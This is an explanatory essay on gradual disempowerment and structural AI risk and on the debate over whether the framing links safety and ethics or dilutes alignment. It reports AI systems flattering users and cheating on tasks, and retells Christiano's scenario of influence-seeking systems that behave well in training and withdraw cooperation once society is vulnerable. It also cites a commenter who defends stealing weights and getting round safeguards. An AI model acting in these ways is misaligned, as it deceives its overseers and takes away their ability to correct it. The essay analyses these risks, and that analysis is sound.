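# Gradual disempowerment and structural AI risk: common ground with AI ethics and governance, or a dilution of alignment?

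## What structural risk and gradual disempowerment mean, and the fields they touch

Structural AI risk arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions, rather than from one faulty system or one malicious user. Its best-known form is gradual disempowerment, the lasting loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without any coordinated seizure of power. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues.

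Most governments, for example, depend largely on taxing what their citizens earn, so they have a reason to keep those citizens educated and productive. Suppose that over twenty years AI systems take over most paid work, and taxes on AI profits replace the lost revenue. A government could then neglect its citizens without losing revenue, and strikes would disrupt little. Citizens would lose this leverage even if elections continued, no AI system disobeyed an order and nobody staged a coup. Kulveit and colleagues see a partial precedent in "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar income and depend less on their citizens.

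Much of the worry about advanced AI has instead been about AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control against human wishes. The main technical response is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A slow scenario about jobs, taxes and accountability is easier for a legislator or a sociologist to recognise than a takeover. People who work on AI disagree about the effect of this familiarity. It may help the worry about losing control reach audiences that had dismissed it, or it may lead those audiences to reduce it to the ordinary worries they already had about power, labour and institutions.

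### Safety, ethics and governance

AI safety is the research community concerned mainly with failures of capable AI systems, including loss of control and extinction. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could end humanity. A later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, reframed this concern as engineering problems, such as reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing the task, and supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check.

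AI ethics is the research community concerned mainly with fairness, accountability and the harms of deployed AI systems. It draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Ethics and safety researchers often explain the same failure differently. As Roytburg and Miller describe it, a safety researcher tends to look for a wrongly specified objective, while an ethics researcher looks for the historical inequities that a system has absorbed and now repeats at scale. So safety researchers treat "alignment" as a problem of control, while ethics researchers ask whose values the system is supposed to follow.

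Ethics and safety papers use different vocabulary. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. They found racial disparity, injustice, facial recognition and the lack of recourse against automated decisions almost only in the ethics papers, and catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks almost only in the safety papers. The two fields also publish in different places. Ethics researchers have two main conferences, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society), both dating from 2018. Safety researchers have no peer-reviewed conference of their own and release much of their newest work as preprints and blog posts. Kulveit and colleagues released a preprint first, and a version later appeared at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces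 Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

AI governance covers the laws, institutions and policies that steer how AI is built and used, and the study of them. The field includes law, economics, political science and philosophy. It also has a technical branch, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes from AI safety by its purpose. For example, a method for verifying a chip's location helps a regulator enforce a rule but does not directly make any AI system safer. Governance researchers write for handbooks such as *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (edited by Bullock, Chen and colleagues), for policy outlets, and in long institute reports such as *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI.

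Safety and ethics researchers have quarrelled for years over priorities. They usually invoke the distraction argument, the claim that attention to one class of AI risk takes attention and resources from another. Roytburg and Miller set out a version in which talk of extinction draws money and talent away from harms that marginalised people suffer now. Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of the Oxford handbook, considered the conflict often misplaced, because different risks call for much of the same research and policy work.

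### Earlier accounts of slow or structural failure

The idea that AI could do grave harm without anyone misbehaving predates the 2025 paper. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to sorting AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, where a person uses it for bad ends. They argued that both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm. Their counterexample was the European railway network of 1914. The trains ran as designed, but on a prominent account of the First World War's origins, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, which helped bring on a war that few of them wanted. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe conceded.

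They saw AI and the situation around it as affecting each other. AI can change the situation in which people decide. If it lets one state track another's missile submarines, both have a reason to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system takes part in the fighting. The situation can also make AI more dangerous. Investigators later found that the Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018 had detected the victim in time to brake, though commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

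To identify structural risks, Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked whether the risk would have fallen much if a single person had behaved better. If not, better engineers and stricter punishment will not help much, and the remedy has to be collective, such as norms, regulation or treaties. This is why they wanted social scientists and historians to join the discussion. Their examples of structural harm included monopoly, the displacement of workers and the erosion of privacy, and the literature on each developed independently of fears of runaway AI. The category therefore mixed old social concerns with new strategic ones from the start.

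Dafoe later generalised the mechanism as "value erosion from competition". Competitors have a reason to give up safety, privacy, equality, sustainability or anything else people value whenever keeping it would put them at a disadvantage. He wrote that if nobody governs the competition, the long-run future could drift towards whatever survives best in it, whether or not that is good for people.

A month after the article on structure, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano posted the essay *What failure looks like* (2019) on the forum LessWrong. Its two parts describe different failures.

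The first part, which Christiano called "going out with a whimper", is about measurement. Trial and error works well on goals that are easy to measure over short periods, such as persuading a voter, and badly on goals that are not, such as helping the voter work out what to believe. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so it widens the gap between the two kinds of goal. In his scenario, police forces drive down reported crime, eventually by suppressing complaints, and companies raise profits, eventually by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. People notice and fix the measures for a while, until the fixes become too complex for human reasoning and are left to machines that are also optimized for something measurable. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, and people do get richer for a time.

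The second part describes a sudden failure. Training searches through a huge number of policies and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence for its own sake would also score well, because behaving well during training is a sensible way to gain influence. Selecting for systems that seem pleasant would therefore reward influence-seeking ones too. These systems make themselves useful until society depends on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed together. When society is vulnerable, perhaps because of a war or a serious cyberattack, they stop cooperating.

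Two of Christiano's points bear on later disputes. The essay presents both parts as what happens if people fail to solve "intent alignment", the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its operators want. The whimper is therefore still an alignment failure. After a press retelling that involved no armed force, Christiano explained in an exchange under the essay that "influence" included control of the military, and that the slow phase might last only about a year of calendar time before a takeover.

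In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) applied the contrast between slow and sudden harm to existential risk, usually defined as the risk of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. She distinguished a decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale catastrophe, from an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover until "a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". She illustrated the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have ruined public debate, surveillance has destroyed trust, and a tech-owning elite holds most wealth. An AI-driven attack then cuts power across three continents, and governments no longer have the public trust or the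 capacity to respond together.

AI ethics researchers study the kinds of events that precede the blackout in that scenario. Kasirzadeh concluded that if social harms can add up to an existential catastrophe, then the strict separation between social and existential risk is unsound, and the accumulative view gives the two sides a common framework. She still wanted both central control over the most advanced AI development and a network of sector-specific monitors to catch harms as they compound.

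### The argument of Kulveit and colleagues

Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a collapse, but the one Kulveit and colleagues describe could unfold while the economy grows and public services run normally. They start with why institutions serve people, even imperfectly. One reason is that people deliberately influence them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions have needed people. Kulveit and colleagues think this second reason is more important, and harder to see because it has always been true.

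The three systems the paper examines, the economy, the state and culture, have each needed people in a different way. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Workers spend their wages, so firms produce roughly what people want. States have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and according to Charles Tilly's historical account, which the paper adopts, this need pushed rulers towards schooling and political rights. Even a dictator needs police who will obey. Culture has needed human minds to carry it, so a destructive ideology can spread but tends to disappear if it ruins its followers.

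AI could remove the need for people because it may substitute for human thought across nearly all work, whereas earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into other jobs. This could happen even if nobody wants it. A company that insists on human oversight falls behind one that does not, and a state that keeps humans in its military planning fears a rival that has stopped. When a job looks likely to be automated, firms and students invest less in learning it, which speeds up the change. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete, so the early effects could look beneficial.

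The argument also covers incentives that are already bad. Platforms profit from compulsive use, and firms profit from weak regulation. AI systems may pursue such rewards more effectively than people do, and this could happen even where people keep their jobs.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems won't necessarily correct each other, because influence between them need not serve human welfare. Laws can restrain how companies use their money, but companies can just as easily spend it on lobbying and advertising. Intervention can also turn an economic problem into a political one. The state could, for instance, tax AI companies and support people who lose work. But if citizens live on state payments, they depend entirely on a state that no longer depends on them economically, just when automated policing makes protest less of a threat.

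"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two end states. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable, perhaps richer than now, but most economic and political decisions are made without them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to obtain land, energy or food because AI-run activity outbids them, which could end in human extinction.

The argument goes beyond Christiano's in holding that aligning individual systems is not enough, because the drift can continue "even while each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals". The paper uses "alignment" more broadly than the definition above, to mean how well any system, including a market or a state, satisfies what humans want. A society full of obedient AI systems can therefore be misaligned. Gradual disempowerment also differs from power concentration, in which a few people end up with most of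 the power. Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI may concentrate power among people, but add that much of it could pass to AI systems themselves, because the work would be too fast and complex for its nominal owners to oversee.

"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes measuring and strengthening human influence, limiting AI's influence, and researching "ecosystem alignment", which means keeping human values and agency in a society of interacting people and machines. The paper predicts that limits on AI will mostly be stopgaps, because whoever ignores them gains an advantage, and it states that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

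The steps rest on different kinds of support. A historical literature supports the claim that states and firms depend on people. The claim that AI will replace people across almost all functions is a forecast, and the claim that the three systems will fail together and permanently is a judgement about how large societies behave. Critics focus on this last claim. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both leave out the resistance that such changes would provoke.

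### Connection and dilution

Whether a framing connects fields depends on what counts as a connection. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that "bridging" safety and ethics could mean linking the communities, reconciling their moral and political outlooks, or finding problems that both need to solve. They argue only for the last, and warn that a forced merger could dilute lines of work that do better separately. Agreement on philosophy is therefore too strict a test. A reasonable test has three parts.

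- **Shared problems.** Researchers show how one problem is both an ethics problem and a safety problem. A safety paper that mentions fairness in its introduction does not meet this standard.
- **Joint work.** People from the different fields write papers, design evaluations or draft standards together, and change their methods or priorities as a result.
- **Policy that addresses the alignment concern.** A law or public programme deals with whether people can still direct and correct AI systems, and the institutions that run on them, once those systems outperform people.

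A concern is diluted when it loses its specific content or its resources as it is merged into broader ones. Content is lost when people use "gradual disempowerment" to mean job losses or the power of large technology companies, and no longer the possibility that control passes to AI systems. For example, a parliament might cite the paper in support of a tax on AI profits that pays for a basic income, and do nothing else. By the paper's own reasoning, that policy alone would leave citizens more dependent on a state that needs them less. Resources are lost when researchers, grants or political attention move from alignment to general institutional reform and nothing replaces them, which is the distraction argument with alignment as the field that loses out.

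Co-option happens when people use a concern's name to pursue a different aim. Unlike dilution, it requires intent, or at least a prior agenda. A civil servant who summarises the paper in good faith can still dilute the concern by leaving out the part about AI.

These outcomes differ in which claims people keep when they repeat the idea, and in how they then spend their time and money. Counts of citations and mentions cannot distinguish the outcomes, because the name spreads in every case. The results may also be mixed, since a framing could bring legislators closer to the concern about control while drawing researchers away from the technical work on which control depends.

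## The case that the framing wins allies for alignment

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, reported about a year after it appeared that the idea tends to resonate more than rogue AI with people outside AI safety. He thought the paper had been a great success. He said that the term had become part of the vocabulary of AI safety and was spreading outside the field, and that the *Economist* and the *Guardian* had run articles. A friend had also told him that it was the most discussed paper of the year at Google DeepMind, though Krueger advised treating that claim with caution.

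This helps alignment only if people who find the idea easy to accept become allies who spend time, votes or money on it, and if they then act on alignment and not only on jobs or the power of companies. Krueger's testimony is mainly about acceptance. He has a stake in the paper's success, and he was reporting impressions from talks and conversations, with no survey or experiment behind them. There is a little support from a commenter with less at stake, who thought the framing might steer people towards the wrong solutions but agreed that it seems to get through to many people better. Krueger also noticed that people often use the term in contrast with misalignment, which is awkward if the framing is supposed to lead them to care about misalignment.

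### One idea for many audiences

Krueger listed ten ways to explain gradual disempowerment that he had used or come across. The plainest is that companies are replacing people with AI. He often uses it in public talks because many AI companies more or less openly aim to automate all human labour. Listeners can accept it without believing anything about what machines might want. Another, which puts the paper's main argument in everyday words, is that companies and governments do not care about people for their own sake.

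Critics of capitalism already believe much of the gradual disempowerment argument. Krueger calls "it's capitalism" a decent approximation and a useful place to start with anyone who thinks society treats people as disposable. He adds that governments could also turn on citizens they no longer need, which people on the right tend to fear more, and that "communist" states have killed millions of their own people. Socialists and libertarians can therefore each recognise half of the argument, but they also have to accept the half that their own politics usually leaves out.

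The version about measurement comes closest to what AI ethics researchers already study. Information technology favours whatever an organisation can measure, so companies replace human judgement with scripts and standard procedures, and those who profit can use the money to gain political power. Krueger worried about this before he learned about deep learning in 2012. He thinks it can happen "even with stupid AI", and that advertising and money in politics may already be examples.

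Other versions suit narrower audiences. Some of Krueger's acquaintances talk about a "meta-crisis", the idea that modern crises share underlying causes, and he thinks the basic cause is poor methods of collective decision-making. Others think in terms of evolution, in which those who hand more power to AI outcompete those who don't. Readers of AI safety blogs know "Moloch", a name for competition that makes people give up what they value to keep up. Many people now understand gradual disempowerment as deskilling, where people stop thinking for themselves because they defer to AI. Krueger included this version because it is popular, but admitted that he does not see how it leads to total disempowerment.

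Two of the ten deal directly with AI systems that people cannot trust. In one, Krueger answers the argument that markets will reward safe AI because nobody wants to use a system they distrust. He says people will use it anyway if it is good enough, much as a police chief in a film keeps an unruly detective who solves cases. He compares AI to a button that pays whoever presses it a million dollars, while each press exposes everyone to a 1% chance that the world is destroyed.

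The other places rogue AI and gradual disempowerment on a spectrum, with many cases between them in which people hand over power through negligence. Krueger thinks the two can happen together. In one of the outcomes he considers most likely, competition makes people delegate more and more to AI while developers race towards superintelligence and ignore warning signs, until somebody builds a rogue system.

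This version gives someone who came to the subject because they distrust companies a reason to care about alignment, since the same competition produces both problems. But a listener can agree with the versions about capitalism or deskilling without seeing a reason to care about alignment.

### Why empowerment might attract a wider coalition

In *The New AI Policy Frontier*, Anton Leicht (2025) makes a political argument for expecting allies. He discusses a group of policy proposals rather than the framing itself, but they respond to the same worry, that people will lose economic power and then political power.

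He starts by arguing that the older agenda mostly failed because it conflicted with powerful interests. AI safety advocates had assumed that a few developers, under some government oversight, would build a few very powerful systems. Their policies tried to control who could obtain those systems and how the systems would behave. But developers wanted to deploy quickly, and governments wanted their own industry to win. He expected armed forces to want models that do not refuse orders, and ordinary customers disliked refusals too.

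Leicht thinks visible failures of alignment also made it look bad. OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users, and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3 cheated on tasks they were supposed to solve. He doubts that policymakers see these failures as proof that alignment is unsolved and needs more support. He also thinks the agenda was incomplete, because rules about what a model may do cannot address job losses, or inequality between people with access to powerful AI and people without it.

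The newer proposals try to empower individuals. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, want AI that augments human workers, so that people remain economically necessary. Saffron Huang and Sam Manning want measures that prepare people for AI's economic effects instead of compensating them afterwards. Séb Krier, Justin Bullock and Sam Hammond want to update institutions so that citizens keep a democratic say. Leicht admits that some of these writers would object to being grouped together.

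Leicht expects a promise of continued economic relevance to attract a wider coalition. Most people do not care much about AI policy, he argues, so small interest groups settle it among themselves. The usual promises about AI concern growth and innovation, and leave people wondering what will happen to them personally. A promise of continued relevance addresses that concern directly. For this to work, he argues, the message has to come from someone people trust, so it needs to pass through parties, unions and smaller communities instead of coming from people close to the technology industry. It also needs early working examples, even small ones, because an essay alone will not persuade anyone to reorganise an economy.

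He then describes three obstacles, and they are serious.

- **Companies gain by leaving people out.** Teams of humans and computers beat computers alone at chess only for a short time, and the same may happen in many jobs. AI developers also have a commercial reason to sell complete AI employees, because a customer that has reorganised itself around them will find it expensive to switch supplier.
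- **The public may not want what the proposals offer.** People have to face their own growing obsolescence before the offer makes sense to them. Many may prefer undemanding jobs or state payments, and Leicht expects gradual disempowerment to feel soothing at times if money comes with it.
- **Governments like central control.** Decentralised AI is hard to bring back under oversight. Leicht's precedent is the US government's mostly unsuccessful attempt to regain control of the internet from ICANN, the organisation that manages its addresses. Security officials will also ask what happens if a rival country centralises and pulls ahead.

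Leicht would address the security worry by treating civilian and military AI separately. He suspects this will be difficult, because the abilities that make AI useful in an economy, such as automating work and speeding up research, also make it useful to an army. The obstacle of public opinion matters most to the hope of winning allies, because if Leicht is right about it, the voters the framing is meant to recruit could knowingly choose a comfortable version of the disempowerment it warns against.

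Leicht concedes that none of the proposals is a plan for preventing catastrophe in the way robust alignment would be, but he gives safety researchers an indirect reason to support them. In many scenarios where alignment fails catastrophically, he argues, economic and political institutions break down along the way, so a public that still has bargaining power would be better prepared. This is plausible, but it shows only that empowered citizens could act on alignment, and they might want something else. In the discussion of Krueger's list, one commenter judged policies by whether they spread AI-derived power and concluded that stealing a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) and getting round its safeguards aren't bad, a view that would make the commenter an unwelcome ally for most safety researchers.

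### Cooperation without agreement on reasons

Proposals for an alliance between people who worry about present AI and people who worry about future AI predate the paper. They describe how such an alliance could work, and they differ in how much the two sides would have to agree on.

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, proposed replacing the division between "presentists" and "futurists" with one between people who develop AI out of intellectual interest and people who want it to benefit society. Most of the people in the existing dispute would then be on the same side.

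In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that researchers focused on the long term should take current issues seriously, because policies, research directions and collaborations that begin now could affect long-term outcomes. Those focused on current issues could draw on the other side's forecasting and contingency planning. Neither side has to change its priorities for this exchange to work, as long as each finds the other's work useful.

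Another approach is to identify what people actually disagree about. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, split the usual near-term/long-term distinction into four questions: whether to study current or much more advanced AI, immediate or distant effects, well-understood or speculative problems, and harms of every size or only extreme ones. People who confuse these questions end up rebutting claims their opponents did not make. For example, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's claim that superhuman AI could threaten humanity by citing a survey of experts who did not expect such AI soon. Bostrom's argument did not depend on its arriving soon, and the two actually disagreed about whether it was important and feasible to work on the problem now.

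Separating the questions also reveals neglected topics, such as the distant effects of present technology. Current algorithms might, for example, make inequality permanent. Prunkl and Whittlestone did most of their own research in roughly this area. Gradual disempowerment fits there quite well, since it concerns the combined effects of ordinary uses of AI. It fits less well on the question of certainty, because it still rests on a forecast.

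Relations between the communities worsened in 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems and critics accused it of neglecting harms already happening. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) tried to ease the tension. The subject was sensitive enough that they withheld some of their references and did not name the people who commented on their drafts.

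They suggested that the conflict stems partly from disagreement about how likely AI agents are to escape control. People on the alignment side generally expect that developers will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, while people on the ethics side consider the chance negligible or think it impossible in the foreseeable future. This disagreement leads to disputes about urgency, funding, regulation and one another's good faith. It may also best explain why gradual disempowerment could attract people who aren't persuaded by the case about rogue AI, since they can accept the argument without changing their minds about rogue agents. For the same reason, accepting it doesn't bring them closer to the usual case for alignment research.

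Bristow and colleagues found much common ground between the two sides. Both blame competitive pressure and weak accountability, and both fear that design mistakes will be hard to reverse. The researchers recommended institutions in which separate teams handle separate concerns, projects that bring the communities together, empirical tests of disputed claims, and democratic processes for overseeing AI. They also wanted more "surprising validators", people who say publicly that the other side is right about something. Some joint projects already existed, such as open letters asking the EU to cover general-purpose AI in its AI Act and asking companies to protect independent evaluators from retaliation.

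*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) borrows the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from law, where Cass Sunstein used it to explain how judges can agree on a ruling while disagreeing about the theory behind it. In AI, two groups could likewise support the same policy for different reasons without resolving that difference.

Suppose a legislature considers a rule for welfare agencies that use AI to decide claims. Each agency must employ enough trained officials to review any decision, reverse it, and run the service by hand if they switch the system off. An ethics researcher supports the rule because people the system wrongly refuses, who are often poor, can reach someone with the power to correct the mistake. A safety researcher supports it because people keep the practical ability to stop and correct an AI system. Someone persuaded by Kulveit and colleagues supports it because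 the state continues to need human staff. The law only has to state what agencies must do, so none of the three needs to convince the others of their reasons.

Now suppose that after five years the AI makes fewer and less biased mistakes than the officials. The ethics researcher might let the agencies dismiss most of the reviewers, since claimants would be better off. The safety researcher would object, because the reviewers were kept so that people could take over from the AI. Stix and Maas accept that such agreements can be brittle and may be only a stopgap. This is especially a problem for gradual disempowerment, because the process speeds up when AI becomes better than people at a job, which is also when the two groups' reasons stop supporting the same rule.

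In *We are fighting a shared battle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Deogin (2023) called for a much larger political coalition. On this view, both communities oppose the same handful of AI companies, which impose risks on everyone without oversight. It makes no political difference whether their models are close to superintelligence or are "stochastic parrots" that only produce likely-sounding text, because the same companies cause the harm and the same measures would restrain them. These measures include limits on computing power, competition law, legal liability and copyright suits. Deogin, who worked on solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight), pointed out that much smaller coalitions had delayed it for at least a decade.

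A commenter objected that if the models are just parrots, they do far less harm, and the benefits of AI might justify carrying on. Deogin replied that the essay was for people who already considered the current path too risky. That is fair, but it means the coalition would organise people who are already convinced without winning over anyone new.

Deogin blames particular companies and rejects the idea that everyone is complicit, which also fits poorly with gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process in which nobody has to misbehave, so a coalition could defeat a few companies and still leave the rest of the process in place.

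### Allies who act on loss of control

The American senator Bernie Sanders is the most promising case of an ally who acted. He came to AI with familiar concerns about labour. In *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*, Shapero reported on a press conference where Sanders and several union leaders warned that AI could replace both blue-collar and white-collar jobs. Sanders was also pushing for a moratorium on building data centres.

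In April 2026 Bernie Sanders brought together American and Chinese researchers, including Krueger, at the Capitol to discuss existential risk, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). In September he announced legislation to ban superintelligence permanently and repeated his call for a pause in advanced AI development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

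A politician known for defending workers proposed a law aimed at the loss of human control. That goes well beyond finding an idea easy to accept, even though a ban is a different remedy from alignment research. The proposal also complicates Leicht's view that policies of central control are a political dead end.

It is much less clear that gradual disempowerment persuaded him. Responsible Statecraft reported that at the April event Krueger compared building superintelligence to "summoning an alien species" much smarter than people, and added that humans would then find it very difficult to stay relevant in society. The second remark sounds like gradual disempowerment, but the first is the usual language of rogue AI. Krueger reported that the gradual version resonates better with outsiders, but he also used the older version in a blog post calling for government action, where he wrote about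 AIs that "might go rogue and kill us all".

Unions are a similar case. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, told an audience that a human being has to be in charge of society, not a robot or a chatbot. That is close to the paper's central worry, but she could easily have reached it from her experience of labour politics, and the union's report describes a wider labour coalition that is defining AI as a worker issue. Better evidence would be a union that began with concerns about jobs, then demanded that people keep the power to correct or switch off AI systems, and gave the paper's argument as its reason.

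## The case that the framing dilutes alignment

An idea that attracts allies can also let people already in the field avoid its hardest problem. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, predicted in a short LessWrong post in early 2026 that people would use gradual disempowerment this way. He expected them to misuse the term as they had misused some of Paul Christiano's writings. He argued that those writings ended up giving "intellectual cover" to safety work, especially inside AI companies, that doesn't even try to stay useful for much more powerful systems.

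AI safety is a social coalition as well as a research subject. People who find talk of AI takeover embarrassing or far-fetched have fit awkwardly into it. Ngo expects them to adopt gradual disempowerment because it lets them count themselves as part of the coalition when it suits them, without having to discuss takeover.

A co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper replied that the risk was real but mostly didn't match practical experience so far. Ngo said he wouldn't expect it to match yet. The people who had taken up the idea by then were sincere, and most already believed in takeover risk. If Ngo is right, the people who misuse the idea will arrive later, so the good behaviour of the early adopters is weak evidence against him.

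### How Vox retold Christiano's essay

Ngo's main illustration is a newspaper-style summary of Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Christiano opens the essay by describing the stereotyped catastrophe, in which a malicious AI surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage, and says that failure will probably not look like that. Dylan Matthews covered the essay for Vox under the headline "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier."

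Matthews described the slow half of the essay as a story of human irrelevance, not quite extinction. In his version of the sudden half, people come to rely on AI systems, the systems fail, society breaks down, and persuasive machines keep giving advice that some people follow. He took "influence" to mean influence over other people, as when a founder wins over investors. He left out the possibility that AI systems would control the armed forces and use them against people.

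Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, objected in the comments that the essay's phrasing systematically misled readers into believing that no robot armies seize the world in these scenarios, and he partly blamed Christiano for the confusion. He argued that every effective army would be robotic by that stage, so AI systems in conflict with humanity would have force that people could not overcome. He added that "influence-seeking" in the essay meant a drive for power and numbers and had little to do with charm.

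Christiano agreed that Vox had made this mistake and that he had miscommunicated the end state. But he wanted readers to focus on the last period in which anyone could still act, because by the time robots are killing people it is too late. He also thought that the violent picture makes alignment look too easy, because it leads people to ask how to stop an AI from killing everyone. He thought developers could probably meet that standard for a while with systems that were still pursuing the wrong goals in ways nobody understood. Shulman answered that readers also need to know where the path leads, and that Christiano's focus on how the world gets onto it may have interfered with explaining that.

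Ngo thinks Christiano and Vox both wanted to distance themselves from Eliezer Yudkowsky's scenarios, so each played down the robots a little more. Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* gives evidence of such a wish. Its writer recalled that people worried about alignment seemed to really dislike the comparison with the film, and that Kelsey Piper, who covered AI risk for Vox, had reacted very negatively to it. Christiano's own explanation fits Ngo's reading less well, since he chose the quieter story partly to make the problem look harder. Even so, many Vox readers would have come away thinking the problem was milder than he had in mind.

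Gradual disempowerment is easier to soften in this way than Christiano's essay was. The essay included a takeover, so Shulman could point to an error when a reporter left it out. The 2025 paper defines its scenario by the absence of a coordinated seizure of power, so a reporter can leave out a robot takeover and still be accurate. The part most likely to be dropped is absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to survive. One commenter on Ngo's post had already dropped it, contrasting the danger of AI killing everyone with "humans living in comfort while all the real power is held by AI". Another reported that Rob Miles, who makes AI safety videos, had suggested that "inexorable disempowerment" might be a better name because of the associations of "gradual".

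### Cover for work at AI companies

In an August 2026 essay from his series *What just happened?*, Ngo recounts how, in his view, Christiano's ideas helped to excuse a decade of misdirected research, which is a more serious problem than a misleading article.

He credits Christiano with being right about two important things. Christiano expected AI to advance more smoothly than Yudkowsky did, and he took seriously the possibility that developers would reach human-level AI by extending existing methods, without a fundamental discovery about intelligence. Christiano therefore wanted to work on aligning the kinds of systems companies were already building, and he joined OpenAI to do it.

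One result was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Christiano and others justified it as a step towards methods for supervising systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Ngo says those methods mostly never followed. The technique also made language models pleasant to use, and by his account OpenAI took it from research into ChatGPT, which drew many billions of dollars into AI. Researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic followed a similar path and also described the work as alignment.

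The forecast of smooth progress also became an excuse. Some people argued that rapid progress now would make later progress less abrupt, because it would use up the easy improvements before much more computing power became available. Ngo remembers Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, making this argument in 2022 or 2023. Ngo stopped believing Altman meant it when he heard about Altman's plans to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would create the surplus of computing power Altman had said he wanted to avoid.

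Christiano disputes part of this history. He has argued that feedback training was not very important to ChatGPT, and that training on examples of good conversations would have had much the same effect. Ngo cites an OpenAI result in which raters preferred a small model trained with feedback to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times larger. Beth Barnes, who has also worked on alignment, pointed out that this result is probably inflated because the small model had been trained on the raters' preferences.

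A commenter on the series' opening essay raised a more general objection, that capabilities may have been much easier to advance than alignment, and that any warning that powerful AI is coming will lead some people to race towards it. If so, the companies might have built much the same products whatever Christiano had written. Another researcher rejected the idea that the field isn't trying. He argued that monitoring a model's written reasoning, and using safeguards that work even if the model is misaligned, could make the difference between catastrophe and survival, though perhaps no one would know in advance that these measures would be enough.

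Even if Ngo is right about Christiano, gradual disempowerment may not work as the same kind of excuse. The co-author argued that it is not a convenient reason to do ordinary, product-friendly research at an AI company, and the paper's logic seems to support this. Christiano argued for work on current models, which companies wanted anyway. The paper implies that a company could align all its models and still contribute to the problem by selling them as replacements for workers.

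Ngo replied that the idea is still much more convenient than AI takeover, and that what matters is how badly people want a substitute. For example, a company could fund studies of how chatbots affect workers' skills and count them as research on gradual disempowerment, without changing its automation plans. The paper's conclusions wouldn't prevent this, because the company would need only the term.

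The co-author also described a "funny coalition" of people who have various motives for ignoring gradual disempowerment. Some of Yudkowsky's firmest followers say it distracts from the high chance that everyone will die very soon. Optimists about a particular company say it distracts from helping the good company win. Others prefer neat technical puzzles to thinking about who holds power. If these camps are as strong as the co-author suggests, company researchers are more likely to dismiss the idea than to hide behind it.

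Jan Kulveit, the paper's first-named author, described the underlying incentives in a reply to Ngo's essay. In early 2023 his research group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them room to write out their reasoning, but it published none of them and continued with theory. The group then had trouble keeping people and raising money, and nobody gave it credit for holding the ideas back. Kulveit thinks most people under such pressure gradually come to believe the rewarding choice is harmless or even helpful, rather than knowingly doing harm for money. This supports Ngo's expectation that researchers will adopt convenient ideas, but it also suggests they would find another one if "gradual disempowerment" were unavailable.

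### Present harms and party politics

Ngo was thinking mainly of people who want to stay inside the safety coalition. Jackson Wagner, who commented on the post, was more worried about people who mostly want to discuss present-day harms. He thought several kinds of gradual disempowerment were real long-term threats. But the argument starts from small changes that are already visible, so anyone who explains it has to talk a lot about relatively minor current harms. Those people can then take over the term and draw attention away from extinction, and perhaps from long-term disempowerment as well.

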